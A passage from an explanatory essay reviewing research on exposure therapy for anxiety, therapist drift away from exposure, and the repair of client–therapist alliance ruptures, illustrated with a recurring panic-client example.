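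In the habituation-focused treatment, clients ranked the situations they feared and rated their fear before and after each exercise. They repeated an exercise until their fear had halved or 45 minutes had passed, then practised exactly the same exercise at home. In the extinction-focused treatment, clients named the event they dreaded, such as fainting or an audience's open contempt, and rated how likely it was. They did an exercise designed to prove their prediction wrong, discussed what they had learned, and rated how likely the event would be if they repeated the exercise. For homework, they varied the setting.

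The two treatments did equally well on the main outcomes, which were interviewer-rated distress and client-reported symptoms at follow-up, according to Simply Psychology's summary of the trial, *New Exposure Therapy Focus Improves Anxiety Treatment*. The extinction-focused group did better on secondary measures. Its members' self-reported anxiety fell faster, and 43% of them had made a clinically significant improvement on that measure straight after treatment, compared with 13% of the habituation-focused group. They also spent less of their sessions on exposure, about 11 minutes compared with 28.

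These advantages should be treated with some caution. The researchers set out to show that one treatment was superior, but they did not show this on the main outcomes. Craske, whose theory the extinction-focused treatment follows, helped supervise the therapists. The interviewers were the only people who did not know which treatment each client had received, but the advantages in speed and clinically significant change came from clients' own reports.

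The result for habituation is more secure. Clients whose therapists worked to bring fear down, and spent more than twice as long on exposure, did no better on any measure. Waiting for a client's fear to halve therefore seems unnecessary, at least in these two disorders. Something similar may be true in OCD. *Traditional Exposure Therapy Versus the Inhibitory Learning Approach*, a conference poster by Nadel, Rogers and colleagues (2025), compared the two approaches in 1,328 people with the disorder and found no significant difference in how many improved by a clinically significant amount.

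If exposure can work without fear falling, it may still require a change in what the client expects. In a German study of 605 patients with anxiety disorders, Pittig and colleagues collected ratings from 8,484 exposure exercises. Patients who lowered their expectations more after the exercises improved more, with standardised coefficients of 0.24 and 0.19, according to The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research. But the gap between what patients had expected and what happened did not predict improvement.

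The Rescorla–Wagner formula shows how both findings can be true. It calculates the change in a client's expectation by multiplying the gap between expectation and outcome by a learning rate. Two clients might both board the bus expecting a heart attack with 60% probability and arrive safely. The gap is the same for both, but one has a learning rate of 0.5, so her estimate drops to 30%. The other decides that she was lucky today and has a rate of 0.05, so hers drops only to 57%.

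Mood may be one reason clients differ. In the extinction-focused arm of the 2025 trial, Rosenberg and colleagues found that after exercises clients had expected to go badly, those who generally felt more fear, sadness and other negative emotions lowered their expectations of a bad outcome less. These clients may need more help learning from an exercise that went well.

Expectations can't be the whole explanation, because some fears are impossible to test. *Extinction and beyond* describes a typical OCD patient who fears that blasphemous thoughts will send him to hell after he dies. No exercise can prove him wrong, yet the paper's authors say they have commonly treated such patients successfully by having them face the thoughts and give up the prayers for forgiveness. They suggest that people may simply grow used to a frightening idea, which is close to the habituation that Craske's theory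 plays down. This is clinical experience, not a trial, but it is a fair objection to a theory that depends on disproving predictions.

### Deliberately making patients more afraid

In three studies, patients who felt more fear during exposure tended to do worse, the opposite of what we would expect if exposure worked by producing fear. Richter and colleagues cite two of these studies, both of panic disorder and one with 34 patients. The third, *What happens in session does not stay in session* (2011), examined group treatment for several anxiety disorders and found that clients with lower peak fear generally did better. But people with more severe problems are likely to feel more fear and to be harder to treat, so these studies can't show whether the fear itself did any harm.

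To find out, Richter and colleagues deliberately changed how much fear patients felt. They recruited 124 patients at five German clinics who had panic disorder with agoraphobia, a fear of places such as buses, crowds and lifts. Each patient had 12 long therapy sessions over nine weeks. In three of the early sessions, everyone practised bringing on the sensations of panic, for instance by breathing too fast. Sessions 7 to 11 took place in feared situations. Everyone rode a bus in sessions 7 and 11, and in sessions 8 to 10 patients faced whatever they feared most.

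The treatments differed only in those five sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 63 patients to exposure alone and asked the other 61 to keep their fear up during exposure. Whenever their fear fell by two points on a 0–10 scale, these 61 patients were to bring on the bodily sensations again or describe the disaster they feared. Both groups gave up their protective habits and stayed in the situation until their fear subsided.

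The instructions raised fear in the situations that patients had chosen themselves, where initial fear averaged 4.2 out of 10 in the added-fear group and 2.7 in the other group. The groups did not differ significantly on the bus rides, perhaps because some patients were not afraid of buses.

The table shows the average improvement since the start of treatment on the trial's four main measures. Larger numbers are better.

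| Measure | Exposure alone, after treatment | Added fear, after treatment | Exposure alone, at four months | Added fear, at four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall severity (clinician) | 1.88 | 1.21 | 2.01 | 1.80 |
| Panic and agoraphobia (patient) | 15.14 | 10.74 | 15.92 | 14.28 |
| General anxiety (clinician) | 7.07 | 5.96 | 9.32 | 6.74 |
| Avoidance when alone (patient) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.11 | 1.09 |

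Both groups improved a great deal, but right after treatment the added-fear group had improved significantly less in overall severity (d = 0.46) and in panic and agoraphobia symptoms (d = 0.36). It then caught up, and four months later none of the differences was significant.

Richter and colleagues did not adjust for having tested several outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. But the two p-values, 0.004 and 0.008, are both below 0.0125, the threshold under a simple correction for four measures. The group with exposure alone also improved more in all eight comparisons in the table. The four measures overlap, so these are not eight separate pieces of evidence, but there is no sign that extra fear helped.

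The lack of a significant difference at four months does not prove that the treatments were equally effective. For general anxiety, the confidence interval runs from a trivial advantage for added fear (0.6 points) to a sizeable one for exposure alone (5.8 points). More than a quarter of the patients dropped out before treatment ended, at similar rates in both groups, and others were lost before the follow-up.

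The trial also provides evidence on whether a drop in fear within a session helps. In the situations they had chosen, patients in the added-fear group started with more fear and had a larger drop, about 2.5 points from start to finish compared with 1.4. Under Foa and Kozak's original theory, both should have helped, but this group did worse at first and no better later. The comparison is imperfect because these patients had raised their own starting fear, so the larger drop may not mean much.

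Other analyses in the trial are partly consistent with the German study of expectations. Patients' fear during the first four exposure sessions did not predict how well they did. Patients who still expected disaster before the last bus ride had improved less, and larger drops in expectations since the first ride were associated with larger reductions in avoidance (r = 0.26). But fear and expectations fell together so closely that the researchers could not tell which mattered.

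In 1997 Craske and colleagues found that patients with panic disorder did better when their treatment included bringing on the sensations of panic than when it included calming breathing exercises. Richter's 2026 trial does not necessarily conflict with this finding, because all its patients practised those sensations in the early sessions. Together, the trials suggest that patients benefit from facing the sensations, but not from continuing to bring them on while riding the bus to stop the fear from falling.

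Richter and colleagues also did not test extreme fear. Peak fear in the added-fear group averaged only about 5 out of 10, partly because the averages include many repetitions of the same exercise. The researchers did not record how often patients raised their fear or what method they used.

### Distress as a cost of treatment

Exposure works even though it distresses people, but a more distressing exposure is not necessarily better. Clients usually have to feel some fear, because someone afraid of crowded buses has to board one to find out what happens. Neither the correlations nor the German trial gives therapists a reason to aim for more fear than that.

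Therapists can also sometimes lower distress without giving up exposure. *Graduated exposure to traumatic events decreases distress during prolonged exposure therapy* compared PTSD patients who worked on their most distressing trauma in the standard way with others who approached several traumatic events gradually. Peak distress over the most distressing trauma averaged 88 out of 100 in the standard group and 75 in the graduated group. The gradual version was easier to bear, but researchers have to compare patients' symptoms afterwards to find out whether it works as well.

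When the panic client steps off the first bus with a fear rating of 80, her therapist has no good reason to take that rating as a sign that the ride failed or that it worked. The therapist could ask how likely the client now thinks a heart attack would be on the same route. If her estimate has dropped from 60% to 20%, the ride probably did some good. If it is still 60%, they should work out why before they plan another ride.

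## What happens when therapists avoid distressing their clients

The therapist may not want another bus ride either. She has just spent 40 minutes beside a frightened client after asking them to get on. Suppose she suggests talking about what happened in the next session. The client looks relieved, the therapist feels relieved too, and a month later they still haven't gone back to the bus.

The clinical psychologist Glenn Waller called this *therapist drift* in 2009. In *Therapist drift redux*, Waller and Turner (2016) define it as failing to deliver a treatment adequately, or at all, despite having the training and resources to do so. This definition excludes therapists who never learned exposure therapy, for example, or whose employers allow too few sessions for it. Some therapists drift deliberately and others without noticing.

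The table shows four forms of drift as they might look with the panic client.

| What the therapist does | Why it seems to go well that day | What the client misses |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves bus rides out of the plan | The client has no session to dread | Any chance to find out what happens on a crowded bus |
| Gets off with her after two stops | Her fear drops within minutes | Learning that she would have been safe if she had stayed on |
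| Teaches her slow breathing to use on the bus | She looks calmer and has something to do | Learning that she was safe without the breathing |
| Talks about buses instead of riding one | She feels understood | A test of what she now understands |

Relief reinforces avoidance in clients, and Waller and Turner argue that it does the same in therapists. The client's anxiety makes the therapist anxious, so the therapist says something calming. Both feel better, and the therapist does so sooner next time and may eventually stop suggesting anything difficult.

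*Exposure to exposure* (Kemp, Benito and colleagues, 2023) compares therapists' cautious habits to the protective habits of anxious clients. The therapists' habits include apologising for the distress, ending exercises early and assigning exposure only as homework. If nothing terrible happens, the therapist can credit her caution, just as an anxious client credits sitting by the door.

Session ratings could make this worse. If the client rates the talk a nine and the bus ride a four, a therapist who takes the scores at face value has another reason to keep talking.

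The evidence that therapists avoid exposure to relieve their own distress is mostly indirect. Exposure tends to distress therapists who are new to delivering it, according to *Therapist perceptions of experiential training for exposure therapy*. But *Correlates of Therapist Drift in Psychological Practice* (Speers, Bhullar and colleagues, 2022) describes a German survey in which therapists did not give their own distress as a strong reason for avoiding exposure. They worried more that patients could not cope with it. *Therapist beliefs about exposure therapy implementation* (Meyer, Kelly and Deacon, 2020) likewise connects therapists' cautious habits with the belief that these protect the client. A therapist could sincerely believe this and still be motivated by her own relief, but a survey would not reveal it.

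Some clinicians fear that a client will break if they ask her to change anything, although she may already spend most of her week in great distress. The psychologist Paul Meehl mocked this attitude as a "spun-glass theory of the mind".

### How seldom and how cautiously therapists use exposure

Survey estimates of how many therapists use exposure vary widely. The figures below come from Speers and colleagues, Kemp and colleagues, and a meta-analysis by Langthorne, Beard and Waller (2023), *Therapist factors associated with intent to use exposure therapy*.

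| Published | Therapists | Use of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 207 US psychologists, asked about PTSD | 17% used it |
| 2004 | US psychologists who regularly treated anxiety disorders | 12% to 38% used it, though 71% described their approach as cognitive behavioural |
| 2010 | 255 Dutch trauma specialists | Most did not use it |
| 2016 | 331 US therapists, asked about anxious children | 25.7% used it often and 5.8% always, though 81% described their approach as cognitive behavioural |
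| 2016 | 65 US clinicians, asked about anxious young people | 97% to 98% used it |
| 2020 | 207 Dutch therapists, asked about anxious young people | 80% used it |

The survey results differ partly because the questions did. A therapist who uses exposure with one child in ten counts as a user in the last two surveys, but not as a frequent user in the larger 2016 survey. The 65 American clinicians may also have been unusually keen on exposure.

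Some of the low use of exposure reflects a lack of training rather than drift. Kemp and colleagues cite estimates that only 12% to 28% of providers have been trained in exposure, so many of the others could not deliver it properly even if they wanted to. But they also report that fewer than half of providers with specialised training had ever used it with suitable patients, which more strongly suggests drift.

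Therapists who do use exposure often soften it. In a 2013 national survey of American therapists who treated panic disorder by bringing on its bodily sensations, about 40% also taught controlled breathing. Of those, 70% did so to make the exposure less unpleasant. Speers and colleagues know of no evidence that the breathing helps, and some clients may come to rely on it to feel safe.

*Examining Community Clinicians Use of Imaginal Exposure with Childhood Anxiety Disorders* reports that more than half of the clinicians surveyed often or always had children imagine a feared situation instead of facing it. Only 15.1% often or always left the office for exposure. Imagining makes sense when the fear concerns a memory or something that cannot safely happen, but a child who is afraid of dogs can usually meet a dog. Some of these clinicians may have had back-to-back appointments and no time to leave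 the office, which would be a problem with the service rather than therapist drift.

### Which therapists use exposure

Langthorne and colleagues reviewed 26 studies, with 5,557 participants, of therapists' use of exposure or intention to use it. They could pool results from 21 of the studies. The last column of the table converts two of the results from g, a measure similar to d, into r, assuming the groups were of equal size.

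| Therapist characteristic | Studies | Link with using exposure | As r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in exposure | 4 | g = 1.25 | 0.53 |
| More positive beliefs about exposure | 13 | r = 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Cognitive behavioural approach | 6 | g = 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Older age | 8 | r = −0.24 | −0.24 |
| More anxiety | 7 | r = −0.22 | −0.22 |
| More years of experience | 6 | r = −0.04 (not significant) | −0.04 |

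Most of the studies measured beliefs with a scale from *Assessing therapist reservations about exposure therapy* (Deacon, Farrell and colleagues, 2013). Therapists rate how strongly they agree with 21 statements that exposure is unsafe, intolerable or unethical. By Dunlap's formula, a correlation of 0.42 means that about 64% of therapists in the half with more favourable beliefs use exposure more than the median therapist, compared with 36% in the other half.

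These links are probably real, but they do not show what causes what. A therapist may come to like exposure because she has seen it work, and therapists who already like it are more likely to sign up for training. In most studies, therapists reported both their own beliefs and their own practice, and in some they reported only what they would do with an imaginary client. Langthorne and colleagues rated 25 of the 26 studies as weak.

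Speers and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of therapists' drift from evidence-based treatments of any kind. They identified nine therapist characteristics relevant to drift: knowledge, attitudes to research, anxiety, experience, age, theoretical approach, critical thinking, personality and cultural competency. They conclude that more experienced therapists are less inclined to use evidence-based treatments. But Langthorne and colleagues found no such link for exposure, and many of the studies in the review found none for other treatments, so experience seems to be a poor predictor of drift.

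Ignorance of the evidence only partly explains therapists' choice of treatment. In one survey that Speers and colleagues cite, 25% of therapists thought play therapy had good evidence behind it for traumatised children, but 70% used it.

### Changing what therapists believe

In *Do negative beliefs about exposure therapy cause its suboptimal delivery?*, Farrell, Deacon and colleagues (2013) tested whether negative beliefs about exposure cause people to deliver it cautiously. They taught 53 participants the basics of exposure, then gave some of them information that made it seem safe, tolerable and ethical, and gave the others information that cast doubt on this. Each participant then ran an exposure session with someone playing a client.

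Participants who received the discouraging information planned less ambitious exercises, chose a less frightening task for the session and tried harder to keep the client calm. This is good evidence that beliefs affect how people deliver therapy, at least right after training. The study cannot show whether clients recover less as a result, because it included no real clients.

Trainers can quite easily improve therapists' beliefs about exposure. Kemp and colleagues report that negative beliefs fell by 1.5 standard deviations among 162 community therapists over a one-day workshop. But therapists often still use exposure rarely and cautiously after such workshops, so researchers have tried adding to the training. One team assigned 49 clinicians to standard training or an enhanced version that also addressed their concerns directly. Clinicians who received the enhanced training had a larger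 drop in concerns and reported delivering exposure better. In a 2026 feasibility trial, Kemp had therapists practise in virtual reality after ordinary teaching. Their beliefs improved further, by 0.46 standard deviations in one group and 0.66 in the other.

Therapists' own reports that they deliver treatment well are weak evidence, because most therapists consider themselves well above average. Kemp and colleagues therefore planned to code videos of sessions with real patients. They randomly assigned 36 therapists who visit children at home to either lectures alone or lectures plus exposure exercises that the therapists did themselves. Even this trial's hypotheses are about how therapists behave, not whether the children recover.

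A much smaller study did measure recovery. Six community therapists treated eight young people with OCD. Researchers observed the exposure exercises every week, and independent evaluators assessed the patients. Three of the therapists reached the target standard only after extra training and feedback from the researchers. Eight patients are too few to show whether better delivery led to better outcomes.

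Most evidence linking delivery to outcome therefore comes from recordings of ordinary treatment, and it is mixed. *Optimising Exposure for Children and Adolescents with Anxiety, OCD and PTSD* describes a study of seven therapist behaviours, none of which was significantly related to children's OCD at the end of treatment. Three months later, children had improved more if their therapists had discouraged avoidance during exposure, for example by saying "Keep looking at the sink". But this was the only significant result in 14 tests, and 14 independent tests would produce at least one false positive about half the time.

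A later analysis used 459 recorded exposures with 111 young people with OCD. When therapists encouraged them to approach what they feared and gave in less to their anxiety, fear fell more during the exercise and outcomes were better. In another study, of anxious young people, it made no detectable difference whether therapists acted to raise, lower or maintain anxiety during exposure. Its author suggests that doing the exercises may matter more than how the therapist behaves during them. If so, the panic client would lose more from a therapist who cancels the bus rides than from one who is a little too soothing during them.

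Patients who miss out on the whole treatment can be less likely to improve. Speers and colleagues cite a comparison in which 43% of patients who received cognitive behavioural therapy for panic disorder made a clinically significant improvement, compared with 19% of those who received the clinic's usual treatment. This shows only that fewer patients got much better with the usual treatment, though Speers and colleagues present it as a sign that weaker treatments may make patients worse.

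### Do clients find exposure intolerable?

Therapists who hold back often fear that clients will get worse, drop out or resent the treatment. Speers and colleagues say there is no evidence that exposure worsens symptoms, even in severe or complicated cases. Kemp and colleagues call serious harm incredibly rare. Both teams rely on other people's research and want therapists to use exposure more. A lack of evidence that exposure makes people worse is also weaker than evidence that it does not. Some clients get worse in any kind of psychotherapy, presumably including exposure.

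More than a quarter of patients dropped out of the German trial that deliberately raised fear. That is a real drawback, but the rate was similar with and without the extra fear. Some patients may have left before the two treatments began to differ in the seventh session. Everyone in the trial was receiving exposure, so we can't tell from it how many would have stayed in a gentler therapy.

Clients may think better of exposure therapy than their therapists expect. Waller and Turner cite two studies in which patients seemed more positive about it than therapists were. Clients can also dislike a session and still value the treatment. Among the students in Padua, final satisfaction correlated with how deep the earlier sessions had been, not how comfortable. But those were ordinary consultations, and the clients who most hated exposure therapy may have left before giving a final rating.

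On this evidence, therapists' fears seem exaggerated, though not baseless. The panic client could easily rate the bus ride a four in March and still recommend the treatment to a friend in June. Her therapist should still warn her that the ride will be unpleasant, and should expect some clients to refuse.

### When leaving the manual is the right choice

Some departures from a manual are good therapy. If the client develops chest pain unlike her usual panic, the therapist should get off the bus and call a doctor. If the client refuses the bus but will take a tram, the therapist can start with the tram. Many therapists say manuals make it hard to adapt treatment to the individual, and research on how closely therapists follow manuals gives this criticism some support.

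*Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies in which trained raters scored recordings of therapy. Adherence is how closely a therapist follows the treatment's prescribed methods, and competence is how skilfully the therapist uses them. Across 28 studies, the correlation between adherence and outcome was only 0.06, which was not statistically significant. The correlation for competence was slightly higher, at 0.17.

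Some therapists get better results than others whatever method they use. In the few studies that accounted for these differences, the correlations with outcome were 0.04 for adherence to the method and 0.03 for competence, and neither was significant. Broader measures, which usually combine the two, had significant correlations of 0.15 and 0.23. But these figures come from only three studies each, and researchers did not agree on what they were measuring.

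Therapists who follow the manual closely do not reliably get better results than those who follow it loosely. This does not show that a therapist can leave out the main part of the treatment. Many of the therapists in these studies worked in clinical trials, where researchers train and supervise them to keep them close to the manual. If every therapist in a study takes clients who fear buses on a bus, the study cannot show what happens to the clients of a therapist who never does. Therapists may also follow the manual more closely when a client is struggling, which would hide some of the benefit of following it.

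A manual can also be wrong about what matters. Kemp and colleagues treat long, intense exposure as the standard and count gentler delivery as a failing. But in the 2025 trial of two kinds of exposure, clients did at least as well when therapists spent less than half as long on exposure and did not wait for fear to fall. Getting off the bus while the client was still very frightened would have been stopping too early by the standards of the manual that required waiting. Researchers who score every such choice as drift will overestimate how much harm drift does.

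Waller and Turner accept that therapists need judgement to apply a protocol flexibly, but they say it cannot replace the protocol. They cite reviews in which clinicians' judgement did worse than fixed rules. That research mainly compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. Predicting is a different task from deciding how to treat a client, so the research gives therapists a reason to check their judgement but not to stop using it.

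### Telling drift from good judgement

A therapist might cancel a bus ride because the client looks nervous, and not set another date. Nervousness is a poor reason to cancel, because it is what the ride is meant to treat. A fever is a better reason, and they can agree to go another day. If the client is too frightened to board at all, the therapist can choose an easier exercise that tests the same belief, such as riding one stop on a quiet bus.

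It helps to write down the reason for a change before making it, and what should happen next if the change is a good one. A therapist who replaces a bus ride with conversation might write that the client does not yet understand why she is doing the rides and should be ready to ride next week. If she still has not boarded a bus three weeks later, the reason was probably wrong.

Waller and Turner recommend that therapists track their clients' outcomes and check whether their results are getting better or worse. For the panic client, the record should include how many buses she took as well as how anxious she felt, since she could lower her anxiety by staying at home. Supervisors can help, but they too tend to overrate the therapists they supervise and may avoid challenging them. They should therefore watch recordings rather than rely on the therapist's account.

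A therapist's reason for departing from protocol with one client is often unclear, because most departures have a plausible excuse. The pattern across her clients is easier to interpret. If she has postponed exposure for two of her last 20 clients with panic disorder, those two may well have needed more time, but if she has postponed it for 16, the most likely explanation is that she finds it hard to watch people panic.

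## Tension between client and therapist, and its repair

A therapist who does insist on the bus ride may have to deal with the client's anger or silence instead. Researchers call a strain like this a *rupture*, which means a disagreement about the goals or tasks of therapy, or a loss of trust or respect between client and therapist. Safran, Muran and Eubanks-Carter (2011), in *Repairing Alliance Ruptures*, also apply the word to minor tensions that the two people barely notice.

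### Withdrawal and confrontation

Muran, Eubanks and Wallner Samstag (2022), in *Rupture in a Wicked and Wonderful World*, distinguish two forms of rupture. In a withdrawal, one person moves away from the other or hides what they think to keep the peace. For example, a therapist might propose that a client ride the bus at rush hour. The client says, "Sure, if you think that's best," and starts talking about her sister's new flat. When the therapist asks whether Thursday would suit her, she looks at the clock and says, "Thursday's fine."

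In a confrontation, one person criticises the other or tries to control them. Here the client might answer, "You keep telling me it's safe, but it isn't your heart." The therapist says they have been over this already. "You've been over it," the client says. "I don't think you listen to me."

Therapists cause ruptures too. The therapist's impatient reply makes the confrontation worse, and a therapist who quietly drops the bus rides to avoid an argument is withdrawing.

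Withdrawal is harder to spot. Bengardi, Eubanks and Cirasola (2025), in *Alliance Rupture–Repair and Treatment Outcome in Youth Psychotherapy*, warn that therapists can mistake a young client's attempts to appease them for a good alliance. The panic client's therapist could easily record "Thursday's fine" as agreement, and the client might rate the session highly for the same reason she said yes.

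### How a therapist repairs a rupture

The therapist first has to notice that something has changed. Muran and colleagues suggest that she use her own feelings, such as boredom, anxiety and anger, as clues. Here she might realise that she is relieved the client said yes and does not want to ask whether they meant it.

Next she says what she has noticed, without accusing the client: "You agreed to Thursday, but I'm not sure you want to go. Have I got that wrong?" Muran and colleagues call this *metacommunication*, which means talking about the conversation while it is happening.

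Then the therapist explores the complaint. If the client says it doesn't matter, the therapist may have to ask again, because clients often fear that complaining will annoy or hurt their therapist. After a withdrawal, the aim is for the client to say plainly what she wants. She might say, "You'd decided on rush hour before I got here." After a confrontation, the therapist tries to find the hurt or disappointment behind the anger.

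The therapist also admits her own part in the problem: "You're right. I was pleased with the last ride and I planned this one without you." Safran and colleagues advise therapists to do this without becoming defensive or telling the client that she misunderstood.

Finally, they agree on what to do. The therapist can explain again why a crowded bus matters, and the client may accept the original plan, or they can work out what is stopping her and choose another exercise, such as a ride at four o'clock. Muran and colleagues also describe a shorter repair, in which the therapist senses that a client is reluctant to do an exposure exercise and changes it without discussion. Waller and Turner might call the same change therapist drift if the new exercise no longer tests what the client fears.

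In some repairs, the therapist and client also look for a pattern in the client's life. Safran and colleagues describe Liz, a 26-year-old with a history of depression and of relationships with domineering men. Therapy seemed to be going well, but her therapist noticed that he kept asking concrete questions to keep things running smoothly, and he doubted that she was emotionally involved in what she said. When he told her about the questions, she said he was in charge because he was the doctor. They then discussed her need to know what he wanted so she would not disappoint him. In the next session she described, without prompting, how she gave in to men in the same way and then resented it. A rating of how comfortable those early sessions felt would probably not have revealed the problem.

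According to Eubanks, Burckell and Goldfried's (2018) study of clinical consensus on repair, pointing out a client's patterns is generally less effective during a rupture than in later sessions.

### How researchers detect ruptures

Researchers detect ruptures in three main ways. They look for dips in the alliance scores that clients give after each session, ask clients or therapists directly about tension, or have trained observers code recordings or transcripts. The figures in the table come from Safran and colleagues, Muran and colleagues, and Bengardi and colleagues.

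| Method | Who was studied | How often ruptures occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Dip in alliance scores | 44 patients with personality disorders | 50% of patients had a dip followed by recovery |
| Dip in alliance scores | 5,640 adolescents in counselling | 48% of clients, 11% of sessions |
| Direct question | 30 patients in ordinary treatment | Patients reported them in 19% of sessions, therapists in 43% |
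| Direct question | Five patients in psychodynamic therapy, 151 sessions | Patients reported them in 42% of sessions |
| Observer coding | The same 151 sessions | 77% of sessions |
| Observer coding | Several other studies | Withdrawal in 100% of sessions, confrontation in 43% to 91% |

The comparison within the 151 sessions is the most useful, because observers and patients were reporting on the same conversations. Observers found nearly twice as many ruptures as patients reported, and the two sets of reports were not significantly associated. Patients may not notice a rupture, or may not want to admit to one.

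Observers may also count too many ruptures. *Interpersonal Problems and Their Impact on Alliance Ruptures in Psychotherapy* describes a common system in which coders rate every five-minute segment from 1 (no rupture) to 5 (very significant). A 50-minute session has ten segments. If each independently had a 20% chance of containing something a coder would mark, 89% of sessions would have at least one marked segment. When coders find withdrawal in every session, its presence can't distinguish good sessions from bad ones, though its frequency might. In two single cases that Bengardi and colleagues review, coders counted an average of 11 ruptures per session with an adolescent who improved and 22 with one who dropped out.

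Alliance scores can miss ruptures, since a client who fills in the form at the end of a session may not report a quarrel that she and her therapist have already settled. And if a client's score falls only because she was tired, it will probably rise again the next week, and researchers will count a rupture and a repair that never happened.

Even Muran and colleagues, who have studied ruptures for three decades, say there is "too much confusion" about what "rupture" means. They list more than 20 other words for it, from "impasse" to "misattunement".

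### A dip that the average hides

Suppose three clients rate the alliance from 1 to 7 after each of five sessions. All the scores are invented.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dip and recovery (the panic client) | 6.0 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| No dip | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Dip without recovery | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 5.6 |

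The study of 44 patients counted a fall of at least one point as a rupture, and counted the rupture as repaired if the score returned to within 0.25 points of its earlier level in three to five sessions. By this rule, the panic client had a rupture in session 3 and repaired it by session 4. The third client had one in session 4 and has not yet repaired it.

A clinic that looked only at averages could not tell the three clients apart, although the third may be about to leave. If it looked only at the last session, it would spot the third client but miss that the panic client had ever been unhappy. If it looked only at the panic client's session 3, it would think her therapy was failing. Her therapist might then cancel the rush-hour ride for good, just before the conversation that would have settled the matter.

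The client whose five scores show no dip may still have argued with her therapist halfway through session 3 and reconciled before filling in the form, in which case her scores wouldn't reflect the argument.

### Do clients do better when ruptures are repaired?

Catherine Eubanks, Christopher Muran and Jeremy Safran published the main meta-analysis of rupture repair in 2018, and a later book chapter, *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (2019), summarises it. Across 11 studies with 1,314 patients, those whose ruptures were repaired had better outcomes than those whose ruptures were not (r = 0.29, 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.47). The correlation is moderate, but the interval runs from small to nearly large.

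This result comes from comparing clients whose ruptures were repaired with clients whose ruptures were not, so it doesn't show whether a repaired rupture is better than no rupture.

Some summaries describe the comparison differently. Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (2018) reports that patients with repaired ruptures did better than those with unresolved ruptures or none, and raises the "intriguing possibility" that a repaired rupture is better than an untroubled relationship. *Using Interpersonal Dimensions of Personality and Personality Pathology* describes the comparison similarly. But even if some of the studies included patients without ruptures, a result that combines them with patients whose ruptures went unrepaired would not show how either group did separately.

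The correlation of 0.29 is also almost the same as the 0.278 correlation between alliance and outcome. This may be a coincidence. But when researchers use alliance scores to identify repairs, the patients they count as having had a repair are by definition those whose alliance recovered, so the comparison could partly repeat the older finding that clients with a good alliance do better. *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders* reports that the result did not depend on the type of instrument, which is evidence against this explanation, but 11 studies are too few to rule out a difference.

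### Is a repaired rupture better than none?

Luebcke's 2020 dissertation compared repaired ruptures with no rupture among 5,640 adolescents in counselling for problems related to substance use in US military communities. Bengardi and colleagues report that those with a repaired rupture improved more than those with an unrepaired one (d = 0.27), but only slightly more than those with none (d = 0.083). The second difference is statistically significant, but it would put the average client with a repaired rupture above only about 53% of clients who had no rupture.

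Even that small advantage may come from how long clients stayed. A client needs at least three scores to show a fall and then a rise, so anyone who left after two sessions could not be counted as having a repaired rupture. If clients who stay longer also improve more, the repaired group would look better even if the repairs had no effect.

The rest of the evidence on young people is thin. The other five studies in the review included fewer than 100 people in total, and none of the six included children under 11. The five studies generally linked repair to better outcomes or to staying in treatment. In the largest, which followed 44 young people with borderline personality disorder, more repair late in treatment was strongly associated with a fall in symptoms (r = 0.67).

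A newer meta-analysis, *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Babl, Gómez Penedo et al., 2026), examined ruptures without considering repair. It included only studies that had asked about ruptures directly or had observers code them. Across four such studies with 301 clients, ruptures were associated with worse outcomes (r = −0.21). This association makes it harder to argue that ruptures are good for clients in general, though repaired ones might still be harmless or useful.

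The estimate is less certain than its narrow confidence interval suggests. Of the 18 correlations that Babl and colleagues pooled, 12 come from one study of 44 young people. In that study, ruptures in the fifteenth session were associated with worse symptoms but better social functioning. Another 23 studies met every other criterion for the meta-analysis but did not report how ruptures related to outcome, and their results could change the estimate.

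### Does repair cause the improvement?

Improvement may come before the repair, as it may with alliance ratings in general. If the panic client takes two buses on her own between sessions 3 and 4, she may be more willing to forgive the therapist for rushing her and may rate the alliance higher. Researchers would then record a repaired rupture and a good outcome, even if talking about the rupture contributed little to either.

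Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues found that clients rate the alliance lower when they arrive with more symptoms, which makes this more plausible. Some dips and recoveries in alliance ratings may only reflect a bad week followed by a better one. Babl and colleagues also point out that clients who are making less progress may have more ruptures. A skilled therapist could also be better at the rest of therapy as well as at repairing ruptures, so that her clients recover for reasons other than the repair.

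Researchers cannot ethically tell therapists to leave ruptures unrepaired, but they can train some therapists in repair and compare their clients' outcomes with those of other therapists' clients. In the training that Muran and his colleagues developed, therapists study videos of sessions, act out difficult moments and practise mindfulness so they can stay calm when a client is angry with them.

The second meta-analysis by Eubanks, Muran and Safran covered six such comparisons with 276 trainees. Clients of the trained therapists did slightly better, but the difference was not significant (r = 0.11, 95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.30). The training could have no effect, or one as large as the correlation for repair itself. Training is also an indirect test of repair, because therapists may complete it without repairing more ruptures than before.

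In 2011, Safran and colleagues found a small but significant benefit across seven studies (r = 0.15). The apparent disagreement is mostly about certainty. One of the seven studies compared 11 treated patients with 10 on a waiting list, so it mainly tested whether treatment was better than none. Without that study, the 2011 estimate also falls to 0.11.

In the later analysis, training was more strongly linked to outcome when fewer patients had personality disorders, when the training was closer to cognitive behavioural than to psychodynamic therapy, and when treatment was brief. These conditions are hard to separate because the brief treatments in the 2011 studies were mostly cognitive behavioural and were for depression and anxiety. Cognitive behavioural therapists might gain more because their usual training covers the relationship with the client less, or people with depression and anxiety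 might be easier to help in a short time.

Some clients may not need repair work. Zilcha-Mano and Muran (2024), in *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture*, propose that therapists assess at intake how a client usually handles strains in relationships. Repair would then be the main treatment for some clients, an addition to another treatment for others, and no part of treatment for the rest. Nobody has yet tested whether assigning clients this way improves their outcomes.

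## Does giving clients the treatment they prefer help?

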